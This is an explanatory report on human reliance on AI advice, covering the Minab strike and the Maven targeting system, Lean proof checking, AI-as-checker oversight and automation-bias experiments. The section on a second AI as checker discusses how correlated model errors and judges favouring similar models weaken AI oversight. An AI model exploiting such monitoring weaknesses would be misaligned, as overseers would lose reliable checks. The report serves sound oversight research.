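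Later reports described a larger role for AI. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and can recommend targets. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven's recommendations for the first day had included the school site, and that some Central Command staff had trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

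Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Three senators have asked for an investigation into reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated data in Minab, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish that it did. In March, Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and by late October the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

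Many of these claims are compatible. An old label could have entered the database through human neglect, passed into Maven's recommendations, and reached a commander who approved the strike. The main disagreement is over whether the recommendation made anyone more confident or less careful. Bloomberg's sources say it did. They were closer to the inquiry than people speaking in March could have been, but they are anonymous and the evidence is not public. Albergotti's argument that AI would have caught the mistake holds only for a system that examines fresh images or searches the web. If Maven took the building's label from the database, its recommendation added no evidence that the building was military, and anyone reassured by it was counting the same old record twice.

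### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check mechanically. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules. The kernel applies the same test whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof. If an AI produces a proof too long for anyone to read, mathematicians can still know that its conclusion follows, without relying on the AI's track record or stated confidence.

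They do need to trust the kernel. A mistake in it could let a false proof through, so its designers keep it small enough for experts to examine, and other people write separate checkers. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one that can recheck Lean's main mathematical library. A false proof would have to get past both programs, which is much less likely if their programmers worked separately. Users also need to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author leave a gap with the word "sorry" or add an unproved assumption as an axiom, and it has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

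The greater risk is that the computer has checked a proof of the wrong statement. Lean's whole numbers start at zero, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0, and it also defines division by zero as 0. These conventions are convenient, but someone who forgets them can write a formula that looks like the intended theorem but states something easier to prove, or even trivial. The kernel can't detect this error because it has no access to what the mathematician intended.

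Such mistakes are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports discrepancies between the ordinary-language and formal versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems for testing AI provers. A system could therefore receive credit for a valid proof of something other than the original problem.

The remedy is for people to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof. They can also test the definitions. When a team led by Johan Commelin finished checking a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's in Lean in 2022, the team included examples proving that the main definitions had the properties mathematicians expected. A wrong definition would probably have failed some of them.

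Few of an analyst's claims can be formally proved. A proof can establish that a program never reads outside its allotted memory, provided that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, but not that the person using a password is the employee it belongs to. Ordinary checks, like proofs, can establish less than an analyst claims. At the hospital, the firewall log could prove that the server contacted an unknown address, but an analyst might report this as proof of an intruder.

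### A second AI as the checker

Human checking is slow, so many organisations would like another AI to do it. This can help a great deal, but less so if the second system makes the same mistakes as the first. If it agrees with 90 per cent of real flags and only 10 per cent of false ones, it is as good a check as the firewall log. But the backups that led the first tool to raise false flags may mislead the second too. If the second system still agrees with 90 per cent of real flags but also with 60 per cent of false ones, its agreement raises the probability that a flag is real only from 16 to 22 per cent.

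Language models share errors, even when different companies make them. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options and models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

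These studies cover models from 2025 and earlier, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not hold for current models reading server logs. But the likely causes remain. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and some questions are misleading for any reader. Human checkers also share errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

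Shared errors matter less when the second AI finds something a person can inspect. A reviewer can check a reported bug by testing a particular line of code, which isn't possible with a verdict of "looks correct". *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI researchers trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these false problems than the model did alone.

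In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The marked quotations gave judges a little evidence that didn't depend on either debater's honesty. In many real cases no such text contains the answer, so an analyst should expect less from a debate about whether a server has an intruder.

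Since the Minab school strike, Central Command has worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. It also has more open-source information, which is probably the most valuable addition because business listings and recent public images don't carry over the military database's mistakes. An AI that reviewed only the database could have approved the school again. But Maven can't correct the official database, so its flags work only if people act on them, and before the war commanders had bypassed the warnings they already had.

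The hospital can apply the same principle by giving a second AI the firewall log, the backup schedule and the staff roster, but not the first tool's conclusion. The second AI should look for the entries that best support an innocent explanation. If it finds a backup scheduled for 3 a.m., the analyst can check in the schedule whether the backup's size and destination match the transfer. If it finds nothing, that is only weak evidence of an intruder until somebody has tested how often it finds an innocent explanation when one exists.

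## How people over-trust and under-trust AI advice: the experiments

An analyst who knows an AI tool's track record, its stated confidence and the result of a check can still give its answer too much or too little weight. As Shereshevsky notes in the Carnegie essay on military AI, legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will defer to the machine until their approval is a formality. In experiments, people have often deferred to AI, but they have also ignored advice that would have helped them.

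### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the hospital's tool flags a clean server and the analyst isolates it without checking. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. The hospital's tool misses about one intrusion a month, and an analyst who looks only at its flags will miss it too, even if the signs are plain in the log.

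Experimenters measure errors of commission by planting wrong advice and counting how often people follow it. They also need a group that does the task without advice, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own. Measuring errors of omission requires a task in which people could spot the problem themselves and an aid that sometimes fails to alert them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simple flight simulator watched a set of gauges, and some also had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention. The experimenters told the students that the gauges were always right but that the computer was not always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, its users missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the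 gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, about 65 per cent of responses followed it.

Most experimenters measure algorithm aversion by counting how often people reject correct advice, which doesn't show whether the AI is more accurate than those people.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of the partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, most received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing,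 and decided at random whether its recommendation was right.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's background in AI, that is, their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with a modest background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

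But these percentages count changes towards both right and wrong advice, so the peak shows where people relied on the AI most, which may not be where they made the most mistakes. Stronger evidence is that among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than making a new one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. The far end of the curve is also based on few people, as only 25 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

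Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the civilians.

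The rates for wrong advice look low because they seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The cadets made 1,180 easier identifications, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 524 trials should have had AI advice, which is close to the study's total of 516. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of these trials. Only about half of the 516 can have included wrong advice, so the cadets followed it about 7.8 per cent of the time (20 out of 258). The same correction gives 18 per cent for the civilians (143 out of 796). Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its results, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, are better estimates of how often each group follows wrong advice.

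The 44 and 45 per cent figures are even harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. If the total covers every easier trial with AI advice, people who were right the first time and then received advice that matched their answer would count as rejecting correct advice, even though they had nothing to change. Since the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice identifications right, such cases could make up most of their apparent aversion. People who kept an answer that the AI contradicted may have been sure of what they saw, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate this from distrust. They also couldn't measure omission, because everyone had to answer before the advice arrived.

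The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the experiment didn't compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets were also much better at the task than the civilians, who got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right when guessing would have scored about 50. And the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common. The cadets still did better after adjusting for practice scores, but there was no sign that people with more AI background followed wrong advice less often, which weakens the case that AI education made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

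The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters described it as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The civilians' rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Analysts should rely more on a system that has been better tested, as the cadets did, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

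### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest experiment on military personnel found aversion to AI advice. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes using information from either the system or human intelligence officers. According to Shereshevsky, they approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers, especially when they expected many civilian casualties. More detailed information removed the difference. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations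 more thoughtfully.

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that comparing an AI with human officers shows which source people prefer, not whether they rely on either too much. If participants approved 90% of strikes from both sources, the comparison would show no gap, even if many of those strikes were mistakes. For the same reason, it isn't clear that removing the gap improved decisions. If explanations make people approve more strikes, their decisions improve only if the additional strikes are justified.

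The result also seems to conflict with the reports of 20-second checks on Lavender's targets. Both could be true, because people can approve a machine's recommendations quickly when their superiors expect it, whatever they think of the machine.

In experiments reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI-generated information made no detectable difference to battlefield decisions. The researchers suggest this was because participants were confident in what they could see for themselves, and caution that people might behave differently in real combat.

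### Correct output rejected aboard the USS Vincennes

Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be as deadly as following its wrong advice. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of harmful aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

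The US Navy's investigation that year found that Aegis had recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One of them had also picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part. The crew acted against correct information on their screens, but this doesn't show that they distrusted the system, because some of them may have believed they were reporting what it showed.

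The US military, by contrast, trusted automation too much in 2003. Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, after the system's automated identification failed. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

### Security analysts and doctors

There is less evidence on working professionals, but one experiment is close to the hospital's problem. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Fifty-six analysts saw an AI agent's verdict and a short reason for each email, 52 worked without AI, and the rest worked through a queue that the agent had sorted, without being told about the sorting. The agent had made no mistakes on the sample, so Bono created some by switching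 its verdict on certain emails and attaching a plausible reason. Each analyst received 25 emails, including one dangerous email that the agent labeled harmless and one harmless email that it labeled malicious.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' errors with AI | Analysts' errors without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
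| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are too large to attribute to chance. A false alarm barely affected the analysts, who seem to have investigated the email as they would have anyway. A false all-clear made them nearly three times as likely to miss a dangerous email. This is close to an error of omission, although the agent gave an explicit verdict instead of staying silent.

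The analysts' deference may have been reasonable, however. Bono had told them, accurately, that 95 per cent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right. For every 20 such verdicts, of which 19 were right, the AI prevented about four false alarms (21 per cent of 19) and caused 0.29 additional missed attacks. The analysts were therefore better off with the verdicts unless missing a malicious email was more than about 14 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. It might well be that bad in a hospital, where one phishing email can let an intruder into the network.

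Bono, who works for Microsoft, instead recommends automatically closing the emails the agent clears, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts, and spending the time on the rest. In a simulation where the agent's accuracy was 80 per cent, analysts working this way caught 70 per cent of malicious emails, against 79 per cent without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. But analysts in the trial caught 54 per cent of the malicious emails the agent had wrongly cleared, and under Bono's proposal they would miss all of them.

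AI advice can sway doctors more strongly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The gap between the two figures for each group overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from the help that correct ones gave. Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, did include a baseline without AI, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive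 reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations were error-free scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included some errors scored about 14 percentage points lower. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial measures the harm caused by errors in the advice, not the effect of having it.

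Other doctors have made too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases and gave half of the physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases suit a language model because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts, but the physicians with access to the model still gained little from its better answers.

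*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same scan. An analyst who reads a log and then sees an AI's verdict on that log can make the same mistake.

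### Whether the pair does better than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as an analyst does when deciding whether to isolate a server. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

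The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat both people and the AI when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments with the same design, people who scored 55 per cent alone at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69 per cent with advice from an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People who scored 81 per cent alone at identifying birds reached 90 per cent with advice from an equally accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

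The arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose the hospital acquires an assistant that reads each flag and the firewall log and recommends isolating the server or leaving it connected, and that 90 of its 100 recommendations are right. An analyst who follows them all makes 10 mistakes. A more sceptical analyst who rejects half of the wrong recommendations but also a tenth of the right ones makes 5 + 9 = 14. If *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, review reduces the number of mistakes only when

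(share of wrong advice rejected) / (share of right advice rejected) > *a* / (1 − *a*).

When an AI is 90 per cent accurate, an analyst who overrides it will reduce the total number of mistakes only if they are more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 73 per cent accuracy, the threshold is 2.7 times. Reviewers of a very accurate AI therefore need to be very good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and general suspicion will make the results worse. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but a hospital might accept more mistakes in total to avoid a few disastrous ones.

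The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, and the average loss was not stable over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. But a much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a loss again. It used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and by late October had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the performance of AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

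Only 171 of the 1,955 results included this comparison, which is a weakness because researchers who test the AI alone may be studying unusual tasks. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage by hand. The results varied so widely that the average predicts little about any one workplace. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that two models that differed greatly when working alone differed much less when people worked with them. It attributes good collaboration to skill in questioning the AI, checking for errors and relying on it to the right degree.

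### When AI corrects the expert

A decision-maker often sees an analyst's advice but not the AI output behind it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied how people in this position react when an AI catches the expert's mistake. In the experiment, 157 people played students planning their courses with an academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, and then either an AI tool or the adviser caught it. Every student ended up with a correct schedule.

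Participants trusted an adviser less if the adviser had made a mistake, and were less willing to use that adviser again. The AI gained no trust by catching the mistake. The loss of trust tended to be smallest when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but this could be due to chance. The stakes were low, the AI was always right, and Kim and colleagues asked about attitudes and intentions but did not observe whom people later relied on. If the result holds in security work, though, analysts have a reason to hide the errors that AI catches for them, and decision-makers who want to hear about these corrections will have to avoid punishing analysts for them.

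### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Horowitz and Kahn looked at whether people changed their first answer, while the Israeli experiments compared an AI with human officers. Bono's trial compared analysts with and without AI, and Vaccaro's team compared a human and an AI working together with whichever did better alone. The same person could show aversion on one of these measures and automation bias on another. For example, a security analyst might trust an AI less than a colleague and still accept too many of its all-clears.

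Higher stakes seem to make people warier of AI, as in the Israeli scenarios with many expected civilian casualties. Some of that caution is correct, because greater harm from a mistaken strike justifies requiring more certainty, whoever supplies the intelligence. But this doesn't explain why participants would accept the same strike when a human officer recommends it.

People tend to rely on AI more when a task is harder. In the aircraft experiment, participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, where they were less able to check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users in medicine also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Ease of checking may also be why explanations have had such mixed effects. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce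 it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the Israeli experiments, the additional detail may have given participants something to assess.

Experience with the task protects people from over-trusting AI more reliably than knowledge of AI does. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices, though they still got more than half of those cases wrong. In the aircraft experiment, people who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice over 25 per cent of the time, while people with perfect practice scores did so 18 per cent of the time. But confidence in their own ability also leads people to reject good advice, which may be why the physicians gained so little from the language model.

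Earlier research cited by Kim and colleagues also found that people rely less on an algorithm after watching it make a mistake. But in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Analysts usually don't find out about false all-clears, so they can go for months without seeing a reason to doubt the tool when it raises no alert.

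Surveys and simulations differ from real work in ways that could push the results in either direction. Half of the advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, and so were 30 per cent of the later suggestions to the radiologists. Workers who meet one error in a hundred answers may be far less alert, but they may also know the system better and be answerable for the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who hadn't, and found no detectable difference. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but the trial didn't plant any wrong assessments, so it doesn't show how the doctors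 would have responded to one.

The hospital analyst's likely error may therefore depend on the situation. On a quiet night, after months of accurate all-clears, the greater danger is that nobody checks a server the tool has cleared. When the tool flags a server that is supporting surgery, the analyst may be too slow to believe it. Asking for the analyst's judgement before showing the tool's result could help with the first problem, but only if someone also selects some unflagged servers for the analyst to judge.

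## Arranging the work so that human review can catch errors

How managers arrange the work greatly affects how likely an analyst is to catch an AI tool's mistakes. Many organisations rely on human oversight, in which a person can understand, correct or stop an AI system's output. But a person can formally hold that role without being able to do any of these things. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently.

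### What a reviewer needs

The hospital's night analyst needs information that the tool didn't produce, such as the firewall log and the staff roster, and enough skill to tell from them whether traffic is normal. The analyst also needs the authority to leave a server connected when the tool recommends isolating it, and to isolate one that the tool has cleared. If the tool isolates a server unless somebody objects within five minutes, an analyst who is too busy to respond approves the isolation by default.

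The authority to override an AI means little if using it makes an analyst's job harder. An analyst who has to justify every override in writing, but never an acceptance, will learn to accept the AI's output, and so will one whose manager counts alerts closed per hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the output is approved.

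Of these needs, time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an analyst has six hours for review in a shift, and checking a flag against the firewall log takes 15 minutes. The analyst can then check at most 24 flags per shift.

| Flags per shift | Time for each flag | Share one analyst can check | Analysts needed to check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 minutes | 100% | 1 |
| 24 | 15 minutes | 100% | 1 |
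| 120 | 3 minutes | 20% | 5 |
| 1,080 | 20 seconds | 2% | 45 |

The hospital's tool raises about four flags a day, so time is not yet a problem. If managers connected it to every laptop and medical device and the number rose to 120 a shift, one analyst, however conscientious, could no longer check most flags properly. In practice, the situation would be worse than these averages because alerts often arrive in bursts. The last row matches the pace one Israeli officer described for reviewing Lavender's targets. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites such cases as evidence that a person can take part in a decision without controlling it.

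### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first tend to use it as the starting point for their own judgement. One remedy is to have them record their judgement before the answer appears. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to reduce over-reliance on AI with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to reduce carbohydrates. Some decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. As a group, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than displays that showed the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced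 over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Professionals who judge first may also reject more good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first is an improvement only if the AI is wrong often enough, or if the reviewers can tell when it is.

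*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises an even less encouraging randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Only 12.5 per cent of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the final block, physicians who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

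If 0 per cent reliability means that every answer was wrong, physicians in the last block could be right only by contradicting the AI. They did this more than half the time, so they were not simply copying it, but most of them failed to recognise that the system had broken down. At the start, when the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, they would have been right more often if they had copied it.

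The trial has several limits. It tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most systems do. In the last block the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, so the physicians' own evidence was confusing. Neely gives no margin of error for the gap between 52 and 65 per cent, and with so few physicians it could be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

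The results don't contradict Buçinca's, because the two experiments tested different abilities. Someone choosing an ingredient can spot a single bad suggestion by looking at the picture. A physician can notice that a tool is deteriorating only by keeping track of disagreements over many cases, without knowing who was right in any of them.

An organisation can do that tracking more easily than an individual, using the judgements analysts make before they see the tool's answer. Suppose those judgements are right in 70 per cent of yes-or-no cases, and the analysts' mistakes are independent of the tool's. If the tool is 90 per cent accurate, the analysts will agree with it in 66 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Agreement falls to 50 per cent if the tool's accuracy drops to 50 per cent, and to 30 per cent if the tool is always wrong. Over 100 cases, a fall from 66 to 50 per cent would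 be hard to attribute to chance, so the organisation could detect a problem even if no analyst had noticed one. According to Neely, the trial's researchers also favour monitoring patterns across thousands of decisions.

### Prompts, training and planted errors

A milder form of cognitive forcing is to ask analysts a question at the moment of decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest "what evidence would change your mind?" *Considering the Opposite* (Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, 1984) offers some support for this. It found that asking people to imagine the evidence pointing the other way reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. But if the question is attached to every alert, analysts soon click through it without thinking. The hospital could reserve it for rare and irreversible actions, such as wiping a server.

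Training works better when people experience a tool's failures than when they only hear about them, but it doesn't eliminate over-reliance. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Participants who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. In a flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed problems the computer hadn't flagged (*Automation Bias and Errors*, 2000). The hospital's analyst should therefore practise on the tool's past mistakes, including intrusions it missed.

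Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses.

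Planting known errors in the work counters this effect and measures how many errors the reviewer catches. Neely recommends it to any executive who relies on human oversight as a safeguard, along with thresholds at which a person must make the decision instead of the machine. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. At the hospital, a colleague could add staged flags for clean servers and staged intrusions marked as cleared by the tool. If the analyst catches 14 of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent.

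Staged cases must not trigger a real outage, and they are useless if staff can recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may misuse the results in performance evaluations. An analyst who fears a low score may start flagging everything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining.

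### Two reviewers

A second person helps only if they can make different mistakes from the first. In the same flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss unannounced problems. Breast screening gives better results because two radiologists examine each scan and a procedure settles their disagreements. In their 2008 review, *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography*, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that this arrangement slightly increased the number of cancers detected and reduced how many women were recalled for further tests.

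Suppose two police reviewers check facial recognition matches, and each working alone would accept 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 9 per cent. But if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved a match, and so accepts 80 per cent of the wrong matches that get that far, 24 per cent will pass both checks, and the second reviewer will have added very little. Requiring two approvals also means that more correct matches are rejected, even when the reviewers are independent. If each rejects 10 per cent of correct matches, the pair will reject 19 per cent.

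### Practice without the AI

Reviewers can lose the skills they need for review. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual happens.

The most direct medical evidence comes from four centres in Poland, where doctors had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or changes in workload could explain some of the drop.

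Some skills fade faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots still handled the controls well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Those mental tasks are closer to an analyst's work than handling the controls is, which suggests that practice should cover the whole investigation, from the raw log to a decision.

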